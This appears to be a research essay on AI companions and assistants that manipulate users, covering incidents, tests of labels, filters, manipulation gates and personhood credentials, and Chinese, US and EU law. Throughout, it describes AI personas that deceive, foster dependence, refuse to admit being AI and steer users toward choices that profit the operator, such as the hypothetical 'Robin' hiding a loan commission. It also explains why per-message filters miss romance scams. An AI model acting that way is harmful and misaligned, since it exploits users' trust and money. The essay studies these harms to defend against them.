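Wongbandue's death shows that a widely available persona could persuade a vulnerable man to travel to an imaginary meeting. To estimate how often this happens, we would also need to know how many people talked to such personas, how many received invitations and how many ignored them. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gathers several news articles about this one death. Such a database is useful for learning what can go wrong, but its number of entries depends on what the press covers.

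Deaths are especially hard to interpret. Suppose a million teenagers use a platform and 5 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. About 50 of its users would die by suicide each year even if the platform had no effect. Some of them would probably have confided in a chatbot shortly before, because unhappy people look for someone to talk to. To find out whether the platform raised or lowered the number, researchers would have to compare its users with similar teenagers who didn't use it.

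Cases can still reveal dangers that an audit would miss. Suppose a persona invites the user to a real address in one conversation out of 10,000. If people have a million conversations with it each day, it sends 100 invitations a day. An auditor who tested it 200 times, as De Freitas and his colleagues tested each companion app, would have a 98% chance of seeing none. Even a random sample of 10,000 conversations would include no invitations more than a third of the time. The operator is more likely to find them because it can search all its stored conversations for messages in which a character gives out an address.

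## Technical protections and how well they have worked

A search of stored conversations can find an address more easily than Robin's bad loan recommendation, because Robin could use the same words to recommend a good loan. Other protections act earlier or later in the sequence, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Protection | Step it acts on | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Label saying that the persona is an AI | First contact | Tested on people, who mostly knew already |
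| Statement of the persona's aim and instructions | The request | Tested on people, in one conversation |
| Filters that read each message | Building rapport | Tested on generated conversations |
| Gate that blocks manipulative answers | Any step where a manipulator uses an AI's help | Tested on written prompts |
| Manipulation tests before release | All steps, in advance | Carried out with people |
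| Fewer emotional claims | Rapport and keeping the user | Tested on people for attachment, not for exploitation |
| Limits on memory | Sharing personal information | Proposed, with indirect evidence |
| Advice kept separate from sales | The request | Indirect evidence from shoppers |
| Reminders and breaks | Reliance and keeping the user | Proposed |
| Independent second opinions | The request | Proposed |
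| Timely feedback on advice | Reliance | Tested on people, in quizzes |
| Credentials that prove someone is a person | First contact | Proposed |

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

A label that identifies a chatbot as an AI corrects one false belief, that the user is talking to a person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label modelled on what European Union law now requires in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for one side. One group saw no label, a second saw a label before the chat and a banner during it, and a third saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

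The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label having an effect of more than about four points in either direction. Of the participants shown the label, 98% remembered it, but it gave them no new information, since at least 98% of the group without a label said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI.

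Showing people the chatbot's instructions made them argue back more and rate the conversation as more manipulative. The shift fell to 6.3 points, but this was still half of the original effect, even though they had read that the chatbot had been told to conceal what it was doing.

A warning helped Salvi and colleagues' shoppers much less than it helped Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants. This may be partly because the shoppers learned only which books the chatbot would promote, while the other participants read the order to conceal. People may also guard their political opinions more closely than their choice of a free book. Neither experiment tested the effect of seeing the same notice every day for a year, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect may weaken as people get used to the notice.

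A statement of aims is also useful only if the operator is honest. Robin's operator would have to publish the line about loans, which it has good reason to hide. If training on revenue had instead taught Robin to push loans, there would be no such line to publish.

A label should work better against a covert persona, because a romance scam depends on the victim's belief that the persona is human, and the label corrects that belief. The British experiment could not test this because almost nobody in it was fooled. A label might also end a false romance but leave an ordinary argument just as convincing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations with an AI were about as persuasive whether or not people believed their partner was human.

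Scammers won't label their own personas, so the model or the platform would have to disclose that the persona is an AI. Gressel and colleagues tested whether models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would disclose this while playing a scammer's persona. They asked each model five plain questions, such as "Are you an AI?", 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

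### Filters that read conversations

Many developers run a filter over their chatbot's messages to catch threats, harassment and other harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three popular filters on 250 conversations that imitated the first week of a romance scam, with 30 to 50 turns a day. They used a language model to write the conversations because sending real victims' messages to outside companies would have been unethical. Experts on romance scams reviewed 40% of the conversations for realism. The researchers also generated two other kinds of scam conversation and some ordinary chats. The table gives the share of conversations in which each filter flagged at least one message.

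| Filter | Romance scams | Tax scams | Online-shopping scams | Ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 2.0% | 97.6% | 75.6% | 0.4% |
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Perspective (Google) | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers read the flagged romance scams, found that every flag was a mistake, and therefore reported that the filters had detected 0.0% of these scams. One filter, for example, had classed a fond joke about the victim's awkwardness as harassment. OpenAI's filter had still flagged almost a fifth of the scams, so a reviewer who read every conversation it flagged would have found those scams by luck. But honest couples tease each other too, so the filter would probably flag many of their conversations as well.

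The filters failed because they judged each message separately. A message that asks whether someone slept well, describes a hard childhood or mentions a good investment is harmless by itself. The sign of a scam is the order of the messages, with intimacy growing unusually fast before the conversation turns to money. Tax scams are easier to catch because a single message often contains a threat. And because senior scammers take over to extract the money, the company that supplies the model may never process an incriminating message.

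Making such a filter more sensitive would not solve the problem, because it would also flag more harmless messages. Even if it flagged only one harmless message in 10,000, a couple who exchanged 100 messages a day would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

Gressel and colleagues proposed detectors that follow a whole conversation, but did not test one. Such a detector would have to read months of private messages, and talk of money alone would not identify a scam, because honest couples discuss money too. If one long conversation in 1,000 were a scam, and the detector caught 90% of scams and wrongly flagged 1% of other conversations, only about one flagged conversation in 12 would be a scam. The operator therefore could not cut off everyone the detector flagged without cutting off mostly honest users.

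A small test with simulated users shows that how well a detector catches manipulative assistants depends heavily on its threshold for flagging them. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, had language models read short exchanges and judge whether the assistant was manipulating the user. When the models had to answer yes or no, they missed 73% of the manipulative assistants but wrongly flagged almost no honest ones. When they gave a score from 0 to 10 and the researchers set the threshold at 2, they missed 20%. The researchers seem to have picked that threshold because it worked best on these exchanges, so it might do worse on new ones.

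Assistants that planned their approach received lower manipulation scores and won over more of the simulated users. The detectors did best on financial decisions, perhaps because false claims and pressure are easy to recognise there. But this is little help with Robin, which recommended the loan without making false claims or applying pressure.

### A gate against helping manipulators

An AI agent can also help one person to manipulate another. For *Agentic Relationship Harm*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) wrote 110 requests to test for this. In half of them, the user wants to manipulate someone, for example by making an urgent plea for money feel reasonable. In the other half, the user fears being manipulated. An agent that refused to discuss relationships at all would therefore fail the users who need its help.

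The researchers tested a small model, Llama 3.2, running on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents. The model gave harmful help with 69% of the manipulators' requests, and a general instruction to behave safely reduced this only to 60%. The researchers then added a gate that used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to score each answer for harmful help and check it for tactics such as isolating the target or disguising an identity. The gate replaced an answer with a brief refusal if the score was too high or the answer contained a high-risk tactic.

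With the gate in place, GPT-4o-mini found no harmful help. This was almost certain to happen, because the same scores were used to trigger the gate and to grade the result. GPT-5.4 also found no harmful answers after gating, which is better evidence that the gate worked. But GPT-5.4 had rated only 36% of the ungated answers to manipulators as harmful, about half as many as GPT-4o-mini had. Human raters also disagreed about harmful help in roughly one comparison in five, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as harmful.

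In the main test, the researchers told the gate which requests came from manipulators. Without that information, it blocked the answers to 38 of the 55 manipulators and to one of the 55 potential victims. The 38 match the number of answers that GPT-4o-mini had rated harmful, so letting the other 17 through was not necessarily a failure.

The one false alarm came when a user asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to say that nobody else understood them. The model's answer explained how such claims isolate people, and the gate blocked it for discussing isolation. One false alarm in 55 is less than 2%, but with so few requests the true rate could be almost 10%. At that rate, the gate would block answers to many people who were trying to get out of a bad relationship.

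The gate can protect third parties from a dishonest user if the operator is honest enough to install it. It protects much less against the operator, because Robin's operator would have to install a gate that blocked its own sales. Tan and colleagues tested only what the agent wrote, and their gate does not yet control what an agent stores in memory or sends to other people.

### Testing for manipulation before release

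Developers can test a model for manipulative behaviour before anyone relies on it. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes nine experiments with 10,101 people and Gemini 3 Pro. The model had a hidden goal of winning participants over to one side of a question about policy, finance or health. The researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics in one version, and in another gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards also slanted towards one side.

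According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the model used manipulative tactics when told to, and it changed what participants believed and what they did in tasks with real consequences, such as committing money. The results differed between topics and between Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how often it succeeded. A developer who only counted such tactics in transcripts could therefore approve a model that used them rarely but still manipulated people effectively.

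Another weakness is that the measure of success includes people whom the model persuaded by honest means. The comparison group also read cards instead of talking to anyone, so part of the difference between the groups may come simply from having a conversation.

Passing one test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), the models that manipulated most in one task were not reliably the worst in another, and the highest rates appeared when the instructions explicitly allowed manipulation. A test before release is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave under instructions that an operator writes later. The developer of Robin's model could not have tested the line about loans, but it could have tested whether the model would obey an instruction to hide a commission from a customer. It would need to repeat the test after every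 update and include enough vulnerable users to detect whether the model treated them differently. Standard tests missed such differences in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

### Limits on the persona

People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that often expressed needs and so made users feel responsible for them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. A developer could train a persona not to claim needs or feelings, and to accept a goodbye as Flourish did.

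The month-long British trial comes closest to testing such a limit on people. The colder versions of the AI left users somewhat less attached, but the trial did not measure whether those users were also harder to exploit.

It is less clear which human touches a developer should remove. In one experiment reviewed in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot with a human name, informal language and a conversational manner seemed more human than a machine-like version. In another, changing "the system" to "I" did not make a chatbot seem more human overall. Empathetic wording made a chatbot seem more human if it identified itself as a chatbot, but not if it had a human name. Banning the word "I" would therefore probably achieve little, though removing a persona's invented life story might achieve more.

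Freire and colleagues also describe three proposals by Birch for reminding users what they are talking to. Developers could explain, before first use, how human-like features affect people. They could prompt users to edit the character's personality now and then, to make it obvious that somebody designed it. Or they could have the character step out of its role from time to time. Freire and colleagues caution that such measures need testing. A reminder that only repeats what users know may do as little as the label in the British experiment, and users who edit a character may end up with one they like even more.

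Enforced breaks could at least interrupt a ten-hour session like Micky Small's. Heavy use was associated with worse outcomes in the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, but that does not show that making people stop would help them.

Limits on memory restrict what an exploiter can learn. If Robin deleted personal remarks after three months, a debt the woman mentioned in March would no longer be on file in November. This would probably not weaken her attachment much, since memory made almost no difference to attachment in the British trial. Deletion would also make Robin less useful, and it could destroy evidence she might need after a bad loan, unless she kept her own copy of the conversations.

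### Checking the advice

An operator could separate advice from sales by having one system select and label advertisements and another write the advice with no information about who was paying. Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment suggests that this could work far better than a warning, because their chatbot had little effect on what people chose unless it was instructed to sell. But users can't see whether an operator has separated advice from sales, and training the adviser on revenue would bring back the incentive to sell.

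A delay between a recommendation and a signature would give the woman time to compare the loan with another offer. If she did not make that comparison, the delay would not help much, because an AI's influence can last for weeks.

She could also ask a second assistant, from a company with no stake in the loan. In the earlier example, Robin's operator gained $300 from the bad loan against an expected loss of $98 in future fees. If she asks the second assistant about one loan in four before signing, and it recognises 80% of bad loans, she will catch 20% of them. If she also leaves Robin whenever she catches one, the operator's expected commission falls to $240. Its chance of losing her $980 in future fees rises from 10% to 28%, for an expected loss of $274, so it can expect to lose money on the bad loan.

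An occasional check by the user can be enough to deter the operator, as long as Robin can't predict when she will make one. If Robin's records show that she never checks on Friday evenings, the operator can have it recommend the loan then. The second assistant may also earn commissions, or run on the same model as Robin and make the same mistakes. And if she gives it only Robin's summary, it will be missing whatever Robin left out.

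Timely feedback would help her judge Robin's advice as a whole. In the quizzes by Jones and colleagues, such feedback made people much less likely to follow a bad adviser on questions they felt sure about. But someone other than Robin's operator would have to provide it, and a loan may take years to turn out badly.

### Proof that a correspondent is a person

A *personhood credential* would let someone prove online that they are a real person without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as a defence against covert AI personas. An issuer, such as a government, checks each applicant and gives each person at most one credential, as in Friedman and Resnick's scheme for once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. When the holder joins a dating site, software on her phone supplies a mathematical proof that she has a valid credential and has not yet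 used it there. The site learns nothing else about her from the credential. It can ban her for breaking its rules, but it can't use the credential to link her to her accounts elsewhere, even with the issuer's help.

The credential relies on AI systems being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography. Gressel and colleagues suggest a simpler check, in which people ask a correspondent to do something humans still do better than language models, such as certain counting tasks. This check could stop working with the next model, and few people would want to test someone they were falling in love with.

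A credential proves that a person opened an account, but not that the same person is writing the messages. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could verify a dating profile and then hand it to an AI, but they argue that a swindler with one profile can do less damage than one with hundreds. People might also sell or lend their credentials, or have them stolen.

A scam compound would have an advantage here because its captives are real people. The Myanmar division with about 300 staff could in principle obtain 300 credentials from a single issuer, while a fully automated operation would have to buy or steal them. Credentials might therefore slow the spread of automated scams but make captives more valuable to the syndicates.

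The privacy risks of personhood credentials depend on their design. The issuer has to check documents or biometric data, and may have to keep some of them. If the cryptography or the rules around it are weak, a government could force companies to reveal who is behind an account. Websites could still track people through their browsers, and might start to demand a credential for things that people can now do anonymously. People who could not get a credential, perhaps because they lack documents, might then lose access. Adler and colleagues would prefer several competing issuers, so that no single organisation controls who counts as a person online. But each additional issuer would also let every scammer get one more credential.

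## Norms, duties and laws

Most people would probably agree that Robin's operator wronged the woman, but disagree about what the wrong was. The wrong could be what Robin said, whose interest Robin served, how closely Robin imitated a person or how the relationship affected her freedom to choose. These answers lead to different rules, including on whether a companion may tell its user "I'll miss you" when she logs off.

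### No negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI*, by Evans and colleagues, explains why existing restraints on liars fit machines badly and proposes that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time could have recognised as such. The rule applies regardless of why the system made the statement, so nobody has to establish what a machine intends or believes. It also closes a loophole that would exist if an AI only had to say what it believed, since a developer could then train it to believe false marketing claims.

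Under the proposal, one kind of body would certify systems before release and another would judge complaints about particular statements. Either the developer or whoever instructed the system could be held responsible. An operator that fed its assistant misleading information couldn't blame the assistant.

Robin could obey this rule and still sell the loan. Telling the woman that no lender would charge her less would be a negligent falsehood, because Robin could have checked her bank's rate. But if Robin said only that the lender was quick and that she qualified, both statements might be true. The rule almost never obliges an AI to volunteer information, so Robin could keep quiet about the commission.

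Evans and colleagues reply that she can ask Robin, for example, whether she would change her mind after a day's research, or whether an independent auditor would say that Robin had misled her. Robin would have to answer truthfully or refuse, and they hope that a refusal would make people suspicious. This helps a user who already has doubts, but after a year of good service the woman has none, so she doesn't ask. Software could put such questions to Robin automatically before every purchase, so the protection would depend less on her having doubts.

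Another objection is that a government could take over the body that decides what is false and use it for censorship. Evans and colleagues consider this a serious danger. They would mainly punish flagrant untruths and let an AI express any unorthodox view as long as it made its uncertainty clear. A captured body could still abuse its power to decide what is flagrant, but that is a bigger problem for claims about the minimum wage than for claims about interest rates.

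"I'll miss you" is harder to judge because it is a statement about the AI itself. Without reliable tools for inspecting a model, evaluators would have only indirect evidence, though some of it is fairly good. If a companion's software does nothing between conversations, it can't miss anyone then. But a user may hear the line as part of a story she has chosen to join, and Evans and colleagues don't insist that every AI system be truthful.

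### Loyalty to the user

In 2016 the American legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating some online companies as *information fiduciaries*. A fiduciary is someone the law obliges to act in another person's interest, as a lawyer must for a client or a doctor for a patient. Balkin argued that companies should owe care, confidentiality and loyalty to the people they invite to trust them with personal information. He thought these duties should be narrower than a doctor's, since people expect online companies to make money from data. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues extended the idea to AI in 2020. They wanted designers to minimise conflicts of interest between a system's users and its makers, and to make the remaining ones visible.

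Robin's loan involved a plain breach of loyalty, because the adviser took money to recommend a worse product and didn't disclose it. It is no defence that everything else the adviser said was true. A line about commissions in the terms of service might not be a defence either, because a human fiduciary with a conflict of interest generally needs the client's informed consent.

Software that imitates a professional seldom has to meet the legal standards set for that profession. In *AI Companions and the Law*, an interview by Hendrix (2025), Clare Huntington of Columbia Law School pointed out that some companions are marketed as mental health support but lack the training and licence a therapist must have.

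Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against Balkin's proposal in 2019. They argued that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that a company can't be loyal to both shareholders and users if its profits depend on exploiting users. A duty to users would either be too weak to change anything or strong enough to outlaw the business. Balkin replied that directors have no duty to make money by breaking the law, so a legal duty to users would come first. His reply is convincing for Robin, because the woman pays $20 a month and the operator could survive without commissions. It is less convincing for a free assistant funded by advertising, because a strict duty might end that business.

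Whether a companion is loyal to its user depends on why it says what it says. One companion might say it will miss a user in order to comfort her, and then encourage her to visit her sister. Another might say it because users who hear it stay longer. A transcript of the goodbye could look the same in both cases, so an investigator would need to see what the operator had trained the companion to achieve.

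### No counterfeit people

In a 2023 article for *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared AI systems that pass as human to forged money. Forged banknotes hurt the people who accept them and also make everyone doubt the real ones. Dennett feared that counterfeit people would damage trust in general in the same way. He wanted to ban making them or passing them on, and to have AI output carry a mark that devices could recognise, much as photocopiers recognise banknotes.

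Dennett worried about covert personas. Claypool (2026) goes further in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, arguing that even people who know they are talking to software can be deceived into thinking it has a mind and feelings. One of his examples of manipulation is a companion that sends "I miss you" to a user who hasn't opened the app for a while.

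Public Citizen's model law for American states would keep chatbots with "human-like features" away from anyone under 18. These features include suggesting that the chatbot has emotions, inviting attachment, nudging the user to come back for emotional support and offering more intimacy in return for money or use. Ordinary politeness and neutral offers of help don't count. For adults, Claypool suggests milder measures, such as time limits and labels stating that the product has no real emotions.

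Neither version of the norm would stop Robin's loan, because the woman knows that Robin is software, and Robin can earn a commission without having feelings.

The main objection is that a human manner is often harmless and sometimes helpful. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues say the effects of human-like AI are often benign, but warn that emotional connections can lead to over-reliance and threaten users' privacy and autonomy. AI companions have also relieved loneliness in short experiments. Claypool answers that loneliness prompts people to look for company, so software that soothes the feeling may leave them more isolated. This is a plausible hypothesis, but still only a hypothesis. The month-long British trial detected no effect of a warmer manner on people's social connections.

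Removing the human features can also hurt people who have grown attached to them. Public Citizen warns in its own notes for lawmakers that children who rely on a chatbot for company may be at risk if they lose it overnight.

### Relationships within limits

*The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) starts from four values that make relationships between people acceptable. A relationship should bring its members some benefit, leave them room to grow, respect their autonomy and, where one depends on the other, involve care for the dependent person's needs. The paper treats these values as a minimum and leaves people free to decide what kind of relationship with an AI they want, if any.

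Their account of autonomy explains what was wrong with the loan. A person's consent is valid only if she is able to decide, nobody controls her decision and she knows the relevant facts. The woman was able to decide and nobody forced her, but she didn't know about the commission or the cheaper loan. She also couldn't have agreed to this by accepting the terms of service, because people often don't read such terms and nobody can foresee everything a general assistant will be used for.

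Manzini and colleagues also say that developers should not deliberately create emotional dependence, for example with an assistant that makes users believe it missed them. They suggest learning from therapists, whose professional rules combine friendliness with emotional distance. They see a further imbalance in that an AI can play on a user's feelings but has none that she can appeal to, so it does not suffer from her disappointment or anger.

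Critics might object that these values are too vague to enforce, or that enforcing them would bring the state into people's private lives. Robert Mahari of Stanford told Hendrix that people generally don't want the government to tell them whom or how to love, but he thought these services would not become safe on their own because companies have too much to gain from them. Most of Manzini and colleagues' demands fall on developers, which partly answers the objection about intrusion. The objection about vagueness is harder to answer, because a court would struggle to decide whether a companion had left someone enough room to grow.

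| Norm | Robin's loan | A companion that says "I'll miss you" |
|---|---|---|
| No negligent falsehoods | Allowed if each statement is true and nobody asks about the commission | Probably false if meant literally, but hard to prove |
| Loyalty | Wrong | Depends on whether the companion says it for the user's sake |
| No counterfeit people | Not covered | Outside Dennett's ban if the user knows it is an AI; deceptive according to Public Citizen |
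| Relationships within limits | Wrong, because her choice was uninformed | Wrong if meant to create dependence |

The rules differ most on well-meant warmth. Suppose an AI companion tells a widower that it will miss him, then reminds him that his sister is expecting him for dinner. A loyal adviser might do the same, but Public Citizen would object to the claim of feeling, and Manzini and colleagues would want particular caution because he was recently bereaved.

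### China's rules on emotional dependence

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on AI companions. China has gone furthest. Its Cyberspace Administration and four other departments issued measures in April 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The measures took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), gives the full text.

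The measures bind anyone who offers the public in China an AI service that imitates a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, work assistants and educational tools that involve no such interaction. A provider may not

- flatter users so much that it induces dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships
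- use psychological manipulation or similar means to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests
- make emotional dependence, control of users' psychology or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.

Providers must also tell users that they are dealing with an AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use and give a more prominent warning to those who seem dependent. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. If a user is clearly facing a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This duty seems suited to protecting a romance scam victim who confides in an honest AI companion, but not a user whose loss is caused by the provider, since it relies on the provider to act.

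When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep the user there by continuing the conversation. A companion that says "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" would probably break this rule. One that says "I'll miss you" and then ends the conversation might not break it.

It is unclear whether the measures cover Robin. Robin is a work assistant, but after a year of warm conversation a regulator might decide that it also provides continuing emotional interaction. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (董 and 汪, 2026) criticise the measures for loose definitions and for leaving unclear who has which duties. They would distinguish companies that serve users directly from those that do so indirectly, and would consider a user's mental state when deciding who is vulnerable.

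If Robin is covered, the ban on manipulation might apply to the loan. The text doesn't mention intent, but a regulator would have to show that Robin had manipulated the woman and that her decision was unreasonable. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers. At seven yuan to the dollar, 100,000 yuan is about $14,000, which Robin's operator would recover from 48 loans. An order to shut down the service would be a much stronger deterrent.

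On the day the measures took effect, China's two largest AI platforms closed the customised personas with which millions of users had built relationships, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships*. Users had ten days' notice. The companies withdrew the personas themselves rather than losing them as a penalty, and the closures show how a rule against dependence can end the relationships of people who are already dependent.

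### American laws on companions

California and New York impose narrower duties. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it isn't one. The operator must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break.

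New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that do three things: remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that never asks users how they feel would therefore not be covered. Operators must have a procedure for users at risk of suicide. They must also tell every user that the companion isn't human. This notice is required at the start of a conversation, but no more than once a day, and then every three hours if the conversation is long.

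Both states' laws allow a companion to tell an adult that it will miss her, as long as it gives the required notices. They therefore address Dennett's worry more than Claypool's. The notices may have little effect, judging by the label in the British experiment.

Members of Congress have proposed bills that would ban AI companions for minors and make it easier for victims to sue AI companies. Public Citizen supports both. But Claypool also reports that California's governor vetoed stronger protection for children, and that President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to sue states that regulate AI.

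The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's parent company, to explain how they test their products for safety, limit harm to children and make money from users' engagement. An inquiry of this kind is not an accusation of breaking the law.

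The FTC's general powers are more relevant to Robin. American law forbids businesses to mislead reasonable consumers, by a false statement or an omission, about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the business meant to deceive. Hiding a commission on a recommended loan could well break this law. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation. It first obtains an order, and the company faces fines if it disobeys.

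Private lawsuits also rely on general law. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for Sewell Setzer's mother, told Hendrix that a judge had let all but one of their ten or so claims against Character.AI proceed. Such claims need an injury that a court recognises, and Mahari worried about the many users whose harm would not qualify.

### Manipulation and disclosure in European law

The European Union's AI Act bans harmful manipulation by AI systems, whether they are sold as companions or assistants. Since February 2025, nobody may supply or use AI that applies purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban covers systems that have this effect even if nobody intended it, so it could apply to a model that learned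 to misuse users' trust because it was trained to increase revenue.

The woman would not have signed if she had known about the bank's offer, so the loan seems to meet the second condition. The other conditions are less certain, because leaving out a commission may not count as a deceptive technique and $900 may not be significant harm to one person. But the ban also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that the same practice cost 100,000 users $90 million.

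A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It might apply if Robin singled out users in deep poverty, but it would be harder to apply if a user was merely short of money in November.

Since August 2026, the Act has also required providers to design AI systems so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Robin complies because its users know it is an AI, and the duty does not require telling them whom it serves.

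| Rule | Who is bound | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| China's measures | Providers of emotional AI services to the public | Suspension or closure; up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 after harm to life or health |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | An injured user can claim $1,000 per violation or actual losses, whichever is greater |
| New York's companion law | Operators of AI companions | Up to $15,000 a day |
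| AI Act, manipulation | Anyone who supplies or uses the system | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, disclosure | Providers | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| US consumer protection law | Most businesses | An order, with fines for disobeying it |

European consumer law also forbids traders from hiding the commercial purpose of a message or leaving out information that consumers need. The European Commission scheduled a further proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, for the last quarter of 2026. It is meant to address manipulative and addictive design, but it would become law only if the EU's governments and Parliament agreed on it.

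Regulators have already used existing data protection law against a companion app. Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, partly because the app had no proper age checks, and fined it €5 million in 2025. An update to Replika after the 2023 order made some users feel they had lost a partner.

### The assistant that quietly favours its operator

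These laws work best against an AI that hides that it is an AI, encourages dependence or mishandles a crisis. Robin does none of this. It is open about being an AI, claims no feelings and may have said nothing false. The general rules against misleading consumers, which also apply to human salesmen, fit its loan best.

Those rules work only if somebody discovers the commission, and the operator holds the records. China requires providers of emotional AI services to keep logs, which would help an investigator who was already suspicious. Financial regulation may help more, because an assistant that arranges loans can count as a broker with duties of its own. China's measures, for instance, also require emotional AI services involved in finance to follow the financial regulators' rules.

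Outside regulated trades, there may be no commission to discover. Suppose the woman asks Robin whether she should keep her $20 subscription. Robin accurately lists everything the plan includes but doesn't mention that she has used only the free features since spring. No outside company has paid for the answer, she knows who sells the subscription, and losing $20 a month is hardly a significant harm. A lawyer who advised a client to keep paying for work she didn't need would breach a duty of loyalty. None of the AI laws described here clearly imposes that duty on Robin's operator.
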